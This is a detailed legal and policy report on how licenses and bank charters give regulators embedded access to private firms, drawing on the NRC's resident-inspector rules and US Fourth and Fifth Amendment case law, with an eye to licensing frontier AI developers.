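# Operating Licenses and Charters as the Legal Basis for Stationing Regulators Inside Private Firms

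## How a license can put a regulator inside a private firm

Some government regulators work permanently inside the companies they oversee. At nuclear power plants and the largest banks, they have desks, read internal records and question staff without a warrant. The companies let them in because this is a condition of the official permission they need to do business, such as a license or bank charter. *Embedded access* is a regulator's standing permission to have its staff work inside a firm, with access to its premises, records and people, without asking each time. Proposals to license frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise the question of whether embedded access could work at those companies too.

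Regulators have much less access to ordinary businesses. In September 1975 an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company's president refused because the inspector had no warrant. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), he refused again when OSHA returned with a court order. The Court ruled in his favor more than two and a half years after the first visit. An OSHA inspector who is refused entry today still has to go to a judge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *Objection to inspection*, the agency prefers to obtain a warrant without notice to the employer.

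The Supreme Court wrote that an OSHA inspector without a warrant "stands in no better position than a member of the public". A reactor owner, by contrast, must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rent-free office space under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections*. The owner must also let the NRC's resident inspectors move about the plant as freely as regular employees do, once they have cleared the same security and radiation checks. The license gives the regulator roughly the access of an employee rather than that of a member of the public.

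### Ban, condition, penalty, money

Barlow's refused to let OSHA's inspectors in at Pocatello, even though Congress had authorized them "to enter without delay and at reasonable times" any factory or other workplace. The company could go on installing pipes and wiring without OSHA's approval, so the agency had nothing to withhold in response. Four pieces of law put reactor owners in a different position.

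A *license* is official permission without which an activity is illegal. Under the U.S. Code, nobody in the United States may manufacture, acquire, possess or use a reactor (in the statute, a "utilization facility") without one. The ban applies to possession as well as use, so a company has to deal with the NRC well before anyone switches the plant on. The rest of the arrangement depends on this ban, because if a company could lawfully run a reactor without a license, one that disliked inspectors would not apply.

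A *license condition* is a duty the holder must meet to keep the license. Every applicant for a reactor license, and every holder, must permit the NRC to inspect the related records, premises and activities, so inspections can begin before the agency decides on an application. This duty appears in a general regulation as well as in the text of each license, and Congress provided in the U.S. Code that later statutes and NRC rules can change the terms of all reactor licenses. The NRC can therefore use a single rule to impose a new access duty on companies that obtained their licenses on easier terms.

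The NRC may revoke a license for breach of any of its regulations, including the access rule. It may also revoke a license if an inspection reveals something that would have justified rejecting the original application, so an owner can lose the license over what inspectors find as well as for keeping them out. The NRC can also impose fines. *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains that the agency left the maximum unchanged this year at $372,240 per violation, per day. A single refusal kept up for a year could therefore cost about $136 million, which could deter even an owner who doubts that the NRC would close a power plant for refusing inspectors access.

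Finally, the regulator needs money to staff the office it has a right to. Federal law requires the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its annual budget from fees, less certain exclusions, according to the agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). For fiscal 2026, the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reported a budget request of $971.5 million and a professional rate of $337 an hour, up $19 from the year before. The agency still depends on congressional appropriations. During a lapse in appropriations, a notice on the NRC's *Resident Inspector* page said the agency had ceased normal operations, except for critical health and safety functions and some other designated work.

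### What the firm loses if it shuts the door

A permission can give a regulator access to a firm even if it isn't called a license. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the part of the U.S. Code that governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium, instead of licensing them. Its rules for those plants, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still promise resident inspectors "immediate, unfettered access" in almost the same terms as its rules for licensed plants.

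It is more useful to sort these instruments by what the firm would lose if it refused to admit the inspector and the government responded by withdrawing what it had granted.

| Instrument | Typical holder | What the firm stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| License | Reactor owner | The right to carry on the activity at all |
| Charter | National bank | Its powers and its legal existence as a bank |
| Production certificate | Aircraft manufacturer | The right to build an approved design under its own quality system |
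| Deposit insurance | Bank | The government guarantee on its deposits |
| Product approval | Drug company | The right to sell that one product |
| Registration | Any firm the law tells to register | No permission, since it never needed one; perhaps a fine |

A *charter* is the grant that brings a bank into legal existence and gives it its powers. By this test it is the strongest instrument in the table, because a national bank that loses its charter is no longer a bank, while an electricity company that loses its reactor license is still a company, with one idle plant and perhaps others running. Under the U.S. Code, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, may examine "all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. The regulator can also put pressure on affiliates that have no charter of their own. Under the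 statutory text that the Federal Reserve reproduces, a national bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each day that an affiliate refuses an examiner.

For the cases in the middle of the table, how much the loss would hurt depends on the firm's business. Losing deposit insurance would hurt a bank largely because its depositors would leave. Losing the approval for one drug might ruin a company that sells only that drug but barely affect one that sells two hundred. An aircraft maker that lost its *production certificate*, the Federal Aviation Administration's approval to manufacture an approved design under the company's own quality system, would still own its factory and its design. The same legal threat can therefore be weaker against large, diversified firms, which is a problem if those are the firms the regulator most wants to watch.

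*Registration*, by contrast, requires a firm to tell the government who it is and what it does, without any official judgment on whether it may do it. A legislature can impose a heavy fine on a registered firm for turning inspectors away, but the regulator has no permission to revoke. However, if cancelling a registration would make it illegal for the firm to sell its product, the registration is in effect a license, whatever the statute calls it.

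### Working inside, visiting and asking for papers

Regulators can have several forms of access to a firm, and being embedded there is the rarest. A *resident inspector* is a regulator's employee who normally works at the regulated firm's site. The NRC stations at least two at each nuclear power plant. As of late 2022, it had about 150 in all, including those at fuel factories and reactor construction sites. On an ordinary day, the inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check the plant's records of problems to see whether they were fixed. They also talk to employees, who can bring them safety complaints directly, and they sometimes come in at night or on weekends.

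Periodic inspectors, unlike residents, come to examine a particular subject and then leave. Reactors have both kinds of inspector. According to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics* in 2012, specialists from the agency's regional offices carried out 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, covering matters such as security, fire protection and emergency planning, in which a resident is unlikely to be the expert.

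An audit is narrower. The auditor, often a private firm hired by the company, compares the company's practice with a stated standard and reports the results. It usually sees what the contract provides for. A document demand does not require anyone to enter the building. Under an old OSHA manual, for example, senior officials could subpoena records or testimony needed to complete an inspection, while refused entry called for a warrant. Such demands can produce many documents, but the agency has to know roughly what to ask for and receives only what somebody wrote down. A resident inspector can notice a repair crew doing a job badly before there is any document to demand.

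Permanently stationed inspectors may come to see things as the firm's employees do after working beside them for years. The NRC takes fairly strict precautions against this. Resident inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years and must disclose earlier relationships with its staff or contractors, and the agency discourages them from social activities in which plant employees take part. Even so, most of these inspectors live in the community around the plant.

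A right of access also doesn't determine how much inspection takes place. In February 2026 NRC staff recommended changes that, together with others already approved, would cut the baseline program at a typical reactor from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, or 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The staff argued that the agency should concentrate on the most important risks, and that may well be right. But the cut requires no change to the right of entry. The commission proposed a wider overhaul of its reactor rules in September, and none of the ten changes listed in gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) concerned inspectors' offices or access.

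Resident inspectors also need support from their own agency. *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (Lochbaum, 2015) cited a survey by the NRC's Inspector General in which only about half of the resident inspectors felt adequately supported in their jobs. A resident who finds a serious fault reports it to the plant's operators and NRC management. The operators are supposed to correct it, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action. Access only puts the inspector in a position to report a fault, and the inspector must still notice it.

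### Six choices in drafting the condition

The drafter of an access condition has to settle six issues, and their order matters because a mistake in an early one can undo the rest.

In the United States, the drafter first has to know whether the Constitution lets the government make warrantless entry a term of the license. If a court holds that it does not, careful wording in the rest of the condition will not save that term. The Supreme Court declined in *Barlow's* to rule on other inspection statutes, since each depends on its own enforcement needs and privacy protections. So a drafter cannot copy the reactor rule into another industry and assume that courts will uphold it.

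The wording of the duty then defines which places, records and people it covers, how quickly the firm must give access, and whether the firm may warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. Reactor owners, for example, must supply a janitor for the inspector's office, and such detail leaves them less to argue about.

The reactor ban covers persons "within the United States", which works for reactors because they stay in one place. A firm with offices, records and computers in several countries could admit inspectors at home and keep abroad whatever the inspectors most need to see.

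The regulator has to be willing to use the sanction, and it may not be willing to revoke an important firm's license. Congress addressed this problem for nuclear reactors. If the public needs a plant whose license has been revoked, the NRC can order that someone take it over and keep it running, with compensation to the owner. A regulator without such a fallback may find that firms are least likely to believe its most severe threat, revocation.

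The fifth choice is funding. If the regulated firms pay, the drafter has to decide what they pay for and how to keep the payments from giving them influence over the inspectors.

The last is transition, or how the law treats firms already in business when the duty takes effect. Existing license holders are easier to deal with, because the law can reserve a power to change their terms, as it does for reactors. Firms that have never needed a license are harder, because a new ban would make their business illegal the day it took effect unless the legislature gave them time to apply. Even for license holders, new terms stay contentious for a long time. More than seventy years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, one of the ten changes that gHale listed concerns how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing plants.

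## When a license condition can replace a warrant

The first issue for a drafter in the United States is the Fourth Amendment, which bars "unreasonable searches and seizures". An inspector who walks through a company's workshops or reads its files is searching them in the constitutional sense, even if nobody suspects a crime. A search to check compliance with rules is called an *administrative search*, and the inspector ordinarily needs a warrant for it unless the owner consents or there is an emergency.

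The Supreme Court has occasionally written as if a company gives standing consent to warrantless searches by taking out a license, but its decisions are hard to reconcile with that idea. In 1970 the Court ruled for a licensed liquor dealer whose premises federal agents had searched, and in 1987 it ruled against a junkyard owner who had never obtained the license his trade required. A license was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a warrantless search. The kind of business and the wording of the inspection law mattered more.

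### The ordinary rule

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a building's ground-floor tenant was living in part of that floor, which the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow. The tenant repeatedly refused to admit inspectors without a warrant, and the police arrested him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could not prosecute him for refusing. The justices reasoned that a householder could not find out whether an inspector had authority, or how far it went, without risking a conviction.

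The Court also made these warrants, called *administrative warrants*, fairly easy to get. A judge can issue one without evidence that a particular building breaks the rules, as long as the agency has reasonable standards for deciding what to inspect, such as the age and condition of an area's buildings, and the building meets them.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). It reversed the conviction of a man who had refused to open his locked warehouse to a fire inspector during a citywide canvass. The Court expressly left open how the rule applies to licensing programs that require an inspection before a firm may open or sell a product, and said courts should judge those case by case. An inspection before licensing is probably easier to defend than embedded access, which continues for as long as the firm operates, because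 an applicant who objects can withdraw the application.

*Barlow's*, the workplace-safety case from Pocatello, extended the rule to a federal inspection program. The government argued that inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise if they needed warrants. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that an inspector who was turned away could get a warrant without telling the company and return unannounced. The justices were more troubled that the law let inspectors in the field choose whom to search and when. The inspector in Pocatello had said only that the company had turned up in the agency's selection process, and the government did not explain how in its later application to a court. The justices also rejected OSHA's position that its inspectors could examine a wide range of company documents without a warrant, which matters for resident inspectors because they spend much of their time reading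 records.

### Liquor, guns, mines and junkyards

The U.S. Supreme Court allows inspectors to enter businesses in a *closely regulated industry* without a warrant if the inspection law sets proper limits. This exception to the warrant requirement began with alcohol. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal revenue agents had searched a catering business that dealt in liquor. The Court accepted that Congress could give inspectors broad powers over a trade with such a long history of supervision. But it disapproved the search because, as *New York v. Burger* (1987) later explained, Congress had set a penalty for refusing entry and had not authorized agents to enter without a warrant.

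Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell*, the Court upheld the search of a pawnshop whose operator held a federal license to sell sporting weapons. Federal gun regulation was much younger than liquor regulation, but the Gun Control Act expressly allowed inspections of records and stock at reasonable times. The Court reasoned that inspections had to be unannounced, and even frequent, to be a deterrent, and that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows the business will be inspected.

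Congress wrote its mine inspection law more tightly than its general workplace inspection law. In July 1978 a federal inspector went to the quarries of a Wisconsin stone company to see whether it had corrected 25 safety and health violations. After about an hour, the company's president told him to get a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan, Secretary of Labor v. Dewey et al* (1981) held that the inspector did not need one. The law required at least two inspections a year at every surface mine and four at every underground one, with visits every 5, 10 or 15 days to mines that gave off explosive gases. The safety standards were published, so owners could know what inspectors were looking for. Inspectors could not force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a federal court for an injunction, and the owner could then ask the judge to protect trade secrets.

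The quarry company objected that the federal government had inspected quarries only since 1966, so its business lacked the liquor industry's long history of regulation. The justices replied that the age of the regulation was relevant but not decisive. Otherwise, they wrote, new industries that posed enormous safety problems, "such as the nuclear power industry", could never be open to warrantless inspection, however carefully Congress designed the program. This reasoning helps anyone regulating a young industry, including AI. But nuclear power was only an illustration in a case about quarries, and the Court has never listed it among the industries it recognizes as closely regulated.

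In *Burger*, the Court set out the test that drafters now have to meet. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of the cars and parts he held. He had neither. They copied down identification numbers, checked them against a police computer and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. The U.S. Supreme Court held that dismantling cars was a closely regulated business in New York and that a warrantless inspection of such a business is reasonable if it meets three requirements:

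1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to further the scheme.
3. The inspection program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

Meeting the third requirement depends mostly on how the statute is drafted. A warrant shows the owner that the search is lawful and what it covers, and it limits the inspector's discretion. The statute must do the same, with limits on "time, place, and scope". New York's law allowed inspections only during business hours, only at vehicle dismantlers and similar businesses, and only of the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered. It set no maximum number of visits, and the Court did not require one.

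Dissenting in *Burger*, Justice William Brennan thought the majority's reasoning would make almost any business count as closely regulated. A New York vehicle dismantler had to register, pay a fee, display a registration number, keep a record book and allow inspections, and the city imposed similar or stricter duties on many other trades. He wrote that counting the inspections themselves as proof of close regulation would be "obvious bootstrapping". New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a state drafter cannot assume that a clause is valid because the U.S. Supreme Court approved a similar one.

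None of these inspectors was stationed on the premises, and the test fits a resident inspector imperfectly. The regularity requirement is easy to meet, since a firm with a resident inspector expects to be inspected and no inspector in the field chooses which firm to visit. But a limit on time means little when the inspector may come in at any hour. The limits on place and subject therefore matter more, and a clause giving a resident inspector access to everything would be the hardest to defend.

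### Four industries in 45 years

A Los Angeles ordinance let police demand to see a hotel's guest register at any time, and an operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators challenged the ordinance, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

The majority held that, under the ordinary rule for administrative searches, a business must have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing a search. Hotels had no such chance, because the police could arrest the operator on the spot. Providing one is not especially burdensome, since an officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, and the hotel can ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. An officer who reasonably suspects that someone will alter the register in the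 meantime can guard it until the hearing.

The city argued that hotels were closely regulated and so did not need this protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the majority that the Court had recognized only four such industries in the previous 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels, unlike these, were not "intrinsically dangerous". They needed licenses, but so did every business in Los Angeles. The rules about taxes, posted rates and clean linen did not amount to a comprehensive scheme either. If such general rules were enough, nearly every business would qualify.

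The U.S. Supreme Court said the ordinance would have failed *Burger*'s second and third requirements even if hotels were a closely regulated industry. The city argued that hotels would falsify their registers if given time, but the same argument could be made about any recordkeeping requirement. The ordinance also did not limit which hotels the police searched or how often. An operator searched ten times a day for three months without a violation would still risk arrest by refusing another search. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that officers could look only at the register and could not enter any private part of a motel. He thought such a limited check was plainly reasonable, given how often criminals used motels for drug dealing and human trafficking.

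On the day of the decision, Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the ruling appeared to restrict the doctrine of closely regulated industries. Federal appeals courts have since applied the doctrine unevenly. The Third Circuit declined to extend it to producers of sexually explicit images in *Free Speech Coalition v. Attorney General* (2016), and the Fifth Circuit declined to extend it to doctors in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), although every doctor needs a license. But the Sixth Circuit applied it to precious metals dealers in *Liberty Coins v. Goodman* (2018), and the Ninth Circuit applied it to California massage businesses in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021).

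Lower courts have continued to add to the list of closely regulated industries despite *Patel*'s emphasis on danger. They have included massage businesses, which aren't obviously more dangerous than hotels. Continuous monitoring has met more resistance. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit set aside a rule that made charter fishing boats carry location trackers, partly because the agency had not properly answered Fourth Amendment objections. A drafter should probably assume that a new industry's status will stay uncertain until a court rules on it.

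### Is taking a license consent?

Judges have given three justifications for warrantless inspection, often in the same paragraph. Each rests on different facts, so a drafter who relies on the wrong one may leave out what a court will look for.

One argument for allowing inspections without a warrant is that a person who enters a trade that inspectors have always visited cannot reasonably expect privacy from them. This argument depends on the industry, and it applies to licensed and unlicensed firms alike. Its weakness is that a legislature can lower those expectations by regulating more. Justice Potter Stewart made this objection in his dissent in *Dewey*, writing that the decision would let Congress declare any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and then send in inspectors without warrants. Constitutional protection, he argued, would shrink as government power grew.

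Another justification is that the inspection program is reasonable in itself, because the statute notifies the owner and restrains the inspector about as well as a warrant would. This is the justification the drafter controls, because it depends on the drafting.

The third is consent, which can't explain the results of the cases. *Barlow's* repeated an earlier statement that a businessman in a regulated industry "in effect consents to the restrictions placed upon him". The argument has some appeal for a reactor license, because a company can read the access rule before deciding whether to apply. But Burger lost even though he had no license and so had not consented by taking one. Quarry owners in business before 1966 also lost, although, as Stewart pointed out, they could hardly have agreed to inspections that Congress had not yet imposed. In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to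 infer consent from merely doing business across state lines, calling it consent in only "the most fictional sense". And if taking a license were enough, judges would have no reason to ask whether inspections were necessary or whether the statute limited them.

Even where the applicant really did agree to a condition, the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits when the government may make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right. Otherwise a legislature could ban an ordinary activity, offer licenses for it, and require every applicant to waive Fourth Amendment rights. In property cases, judges ask whether the condition is connected to the reason for requiring permission and roughly proportionate to the harm at issue. Under that approach, a condition that lets safety inspectors see a reactor's control room is easy to justify, because the danger there is the reason for the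 license. A condition that let them give the company's personnel files to the police for unrelated investigations would be much harder to justify.

Some business groups accept that such conditions can be valid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief*, filed in support of landowners in the property case discussed below, argued that admitting inspectors is "frequently a reasonable condition of a government-issued license". The Chamber was writing as an advocate, partly to reassure the justices that a ruling for the landowners would not affect ordinary inspections. The word "frequently" also leaves room to challenge a condition that goes too far.

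The license is still useful to the drafter because it gives the firm notice of the inspections and lets the government respond to a refusal by acting against the license instead of entering by force. *Patel* concerned arrest and criminal penalties, so the Court did not decide whether a regulator may suspend a license before the firm has had a hearing. Holding a prompt hearing before any suspension would remove most of the doubt but cause some delay.

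### Access as a taking of property

A license clause that satisfies the Fourth Amendment may still require the government to pay the firm under the Fifth, which guarantees "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A Fourth Amendment violation, by contrast, can stop the inspection itself.

California used to require agricultural employers to let union organizers onto their land at certain times to speak to workers. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, organizers entered a nursery in October 2015 without giving the written notice that the rule required. The nursery sued. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the rule was a taking in itself, however limited the visits were.

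A broad reading of the ruling would threaten every inspection program, and resident inspectors most of all. The NRC's inspectors have a rent-free office in each plant and may stay for years, a far greater physical presence than organizers who visit and leave. According to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog, Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling might affect laws on matters ranging from food examinations to preschool licensing checks.

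The majority made an exception. A law-firm note, *Supreme Court Decision in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, quoted Chief Justice John Roberts as saying that government may require owners "to cede a right of access as a condition of receiving certain benefits". OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* explained that there must be an "essential nexus" and "rough proportionality" between the access and the regulation behind it. The majority expected most health and safety inspections to pass this test. The union rule failed because the organizers' visits were unrelated to anything the state gave growers or to any danger that farms posed. The majority also regarded farming as an ordinary use of land that requires no special favor from the state.

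So a legislature cannot create a "benefit" simply by banning an ordinary activity and then permitting it. The Court had made a similar point in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without immediate payment, and it argued that this was a condition of being allowed to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling produce was not a special privilege that the government could grant in return for growers giving up their property rights.

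They distinguished *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), an earlier pesticide case that bears directly on what a resident inspector may learn. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its products, and it objected to the agency's power to use the data to assess competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that a company that knew the terms when it submitted data in return for permission to sell could not complain when the agency used the data on those terms. Between 1972 and 1978, however, the law had promised confidentiality for information that the company marked as a trade secret, and breaking that promise for data submitted in those years could be a taking.

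The two cases suggest that a condition is safer when the licensed activity is hazardous (selling pesticides, for example, but not raisins) and when the firm knows in advance what will happen to its secrets. An agency that collects information under a promise of secrecy cannot safely withdraw that promise for information it already holds. Access must also be kept separate from disclosure, because a firm may have to show its records to an inspector without having agreed to let the regulator publish them or give them to a competitor.

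### A checklist for an access clause

A drafter can ask these questions about any clause that lets a regulator enter without a warrant. A court may still uphold the clause if an answer is "no," but a challenger is likely to begin there.

1. **Authority.** Does a statute expressly allow entry without a warrant, and does it say what happens if the firm refuses? The liquor agents in *Colonnade* lacked the first of these.
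2. **Industry.** Is there a serious danger particular to this industry, and are there detailed rules for it beyond the access clause itself? A general business license will not do.
3. **Purpose.** Are inspectors checking compliance with those rules? They may report crimes they come across, but the program should not exist mainly to gather evidence for prosecutors.
4. **Need.** Can the drafter explain why a warrant or subpoena would defeat the inspection? A hazard that a firm can hide before the inspector returns is a better reason than convenience.
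5. **Limits.** Does the text say who may enter, which places, records and systems they may examine, and when? For a resident inspector, the limits on place and subject are the important ones.
6. **Selection.** Does the law or a written plan determine which firms get inspectors and how often they come? Leaving this to the inspector invites the objection that succeeded in *Barlow's*.
7. **Review.** Can the firm put an objection to someone neutral before it pays a fine or loses its license, and can the regulator protect the evidence while it waits?
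8. **Connection.** Does each kind of access relate to the danger that justifies the license, and is it roughly proportionate to that danger?
9. **Secrets.** Does the firm know before it hands over information who may see it, how the agency may use it and what the agency may publish?
10. **Fallback.** If a court strikes out warrantless entry, can the regulator still get an administrative warrant without notifying the firm? Congress provided for warrants when it passed the law on international chemical-weapons inspections.
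11. **State law.** If a state is issuing the license, does its own constitution protect businesses more strongly than the federal one?

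## Writing the access duty into a reactor license

An access clause is easiest to defend when a statute clearly authorizes it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides that authority for American reactors, but the NRC itself wrote the detailed access rules, which take up less than a page in section 50.70 of its regulations.

### Four sections of the Atomic Energy Act

Section 101 of the Act bans unlicensed reactors, section 186 lets the NRC revoke a license, and section 187 lets it change a license's terms by later rule. Section 161 lets the NRC require records and provide for inspections of licensed activities, to the extent the Act's purposes make them necessary. Section 161 doesn't mention offices, resident inspectors or how quickly an inspector must be let in.

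The resident program depended on Section 187, which let the NRC add an access duty to existing licenses as well as new ones. A reactor's first license can last 40 years, so without this power, plants that opened in the early 1970s could have refused to provide an inspector's office until the 2010s.

Because the Act leaves the details to the agency, the NRC can tighten or loosen the access rule without going back to Congress. The agency relied on the same four sections, among others, for Part 53, a new and separate set of reactor licensing rules that CustomsMobile reproduces as of May 2026.

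### Section 50.70, clause by clause

The first paragraph of section 50.70, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires anyone who holds or applies for a license, construction permit or early site permit to let the NRC inspect their records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. Because the rule names all four, a company can't let inspectors into the plant but withhold its maintenance files. Including construction permits lets inspectors see pipes and reinforcing steel before builders pour concrete over them.

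The paragraph also limits inspectors to examining what relates to the license or permit, and the inspection must be necessary for the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act or of the 1974 law that created the NRC. A utility could reasonably object if an inspector asked for files on its gas-fired plants. But the permitted purposes go beyond safety, since the paragraph expressly includes section 105 of the Act, which concerns antitrust law.

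Section 50.70 gives inspectors no express right to interview employees, although a separate NRC rule lets them consult workers in private. Someone drafting a new access provision would do better to cover employee interviews in the same clause as records and premises.

The next clause requires the inspectors' office to be for their exclusive use, convenient to the plant, and private enough that nobody outside can see or hear what goes on in it. The location requirement stops a company from housing the inspectors somewhere remote, and the privacy requirement protects employees who come in with complaints. The company pays for heating, air conditioning, light and cleaning. The NRC brings its own furniture, supplies and communications equipment, so inspectors don't have to use the company's telephones to report on it.

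For a site with one reactor, the rule suggests 250 square feet (about 23 square meters), which should hold a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting NRC staff. The mention of a secretary dates from 1979, when the NRC wrote the clause. The figure is only a guide, and a trailer will do. But the company must provide space generally comparable with the other offices at the site and get the NRC's approval for it, so it can't meet the rule by converting a closet.

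The access clause grants inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The words "immediate" and "unfettered" rule out appointments and approved routes. When the two sides disagree about access, they can compare what inspectors get with what employees get. The clause covers the site's resident inspectors and any other inspectors whom the NRC's regional administrator has named as likely to inspect the plant, subject to the plant's usual security and safety checks.

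The last clause, which applies only to power reactors, bans the company's employees and contractors from telling others at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Without it, a guard could phone the control room while the inspector was still walking there, giving anyone cutting corners a few minutes to stop. The NRC probably added this clause in October 1988, nine years after the clauses on offices and access. The NRC's *§ 50.70 Inspections* lists an amendment from that month. The clause covers only messages to people "at the facility", so on its face it doesn't stop the guard from calling the company's head office. A firm whose staff work at several sites would need a broader ban.

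### New duties for old plants

The NRC first authorized resident inspectors in 1977. Until then its inspectors had worked from regional offices and traveled to the plants. On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. The accident gave the agency a strong reason to expand the program, which grew to at least two inspectors at each plant.

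The inspectors needed somewhere to work, so on May 11, 1979, just over six weeks after the accident, the NRC's enforcement staff asked the commissioners to approve new rules on office space and immediate access. According to the NRC's *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (1979), the rules would apply to companies that already held reactor licenses or construction permits, and to selected fuel facilities. The NRC published the amendments on August 16.

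Section 187 required companies to give inspectors an office on the same terms whether they had run a reactor for a decade or were still building one. The agency probably met less resistance than it otherwise would have because it was asking for something cheap, a room and a cleaner, at a time when few utilities would have wanted to argue publicly against inspectors.

### An escort at Point Beach

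One existing licensee, Wisconsin Electric Power Company, soon disputed what the new words meant. It ran the Point Beach plant on Lake Michigan, where the first reactor had started up in 1970. An inspector from the NRC's Region III, which covers the Midwest, questioned the plant's procedures for admitting inspectors. In a letter of October 22, 1979, quoted in the NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the company replied that it would comply by holding an entrance meeting with inspectors and then giving them an escort.

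The company objected because the NRC had changed the proposed rule without asking for public comment. The agency had added the word "unfettered" and removed a sentence about establishing the purpose and scope of an inspection so that the plant could prepare. The company also worried about liability, because it believed the NRC would not pay for damage an inspector might cause. It was prepared to waive the escort for an inspector who knew the plant well and whom the staff knew, but the company would decide when an inspector met those conditions.

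The company's plan would have weakened the rule considerably, although a nuclear plant has good reasons to keep strangers from wandering into radiation areas. An entrance meeting would have brought back much of the advance planning that the NRC had deleted. Inspectors who came unannounced outside working hours might have had to wait while the company called in an escort, which it considered a "minor delay". To be sure of avoiding that wait, they would have had to announce the visit in advance.

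The NRC's lawyers based their answer, relayed in a memorandum of May 13, 1980, on the comparison with regular employees. A plant could require an inspector to complete a training program of reasonable length, or to have an escort while learning the site, if it required the same of new employees. Once inspectors knew the site, the guards had to let them in immediately and without an escort. Any delay at the gate longer than an employee would face was a violation. On liability, the lawyers pointed to the agency's existing procedure for claims over damage caused by its employees' negligence.

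The lawyers conceded one significant point to Wisconsin Electric, that it could require an escort for nonresident inspectors in vital, radiation and contaminated areas. This was the agency's reading of its own rule, and a court might have read it differently. The word "unfettered" could not have settled the argument alone, because the company thought unfettered access was compatible with an escort. The comparison with employees gave the lawyers a test that a guard at the gate could apply.

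The same comparison could be a weakness elsewhere, because it ties the inspector's access to whatever the company allows its own staff. At a firm where most employees can see only their own team's work, an inspector with equal access might see little. A drafter could avoid this by naming the employees whose access the inspector's must match, such as the plant manager or the head of safety.

### What residents can do about a fault

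A resident inspector in the control room cannot order the operators to close a valve or shut the plant down. Orders come from the agency, as when the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987 because operators had slept on duty.

Resident inspectors influence a plant mainly through what they report. The NRC grades inspection findings by color. Green means very low safety significance, White is the next grade up, and more serious grades bring more inspection. The agency calls anything below Green "minor" and generally leaves it out of the public inspection report, though the company must still correct the problem.

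There is some evidence that inspectors catch more in their daily work than on large scheduled visits. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reviewed ten years of findings from the procedure that checks whether companies find and fix their own problems. Of 972 findings, 12 were White, and the special team that visited every two years identified none of those 12. The agency's staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems during daily inspections and when they followed up selected issues. Twelve cases are not many, and the daily inspectors may have had more chances to notice problems. But the result fits the main argument for residents, that they are present when things go wrong.

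### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

Congress and the president have both pushed the NRC to inspect less, or at least spend less on inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, required the agency to report on ways to improve its oversight. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to revise its oversight and security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens" (Executive Order 14300). That July, the NRC told inspectors to carry out the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of aiming for the average.

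The larger cut came in 2026. When the current oversight program began in 2000, it required about 2,165 hours of inspection a year at a typical site. The NRC's staff divided the proposed 38 percent cut as follows, measured against the program before July 2025:

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
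| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
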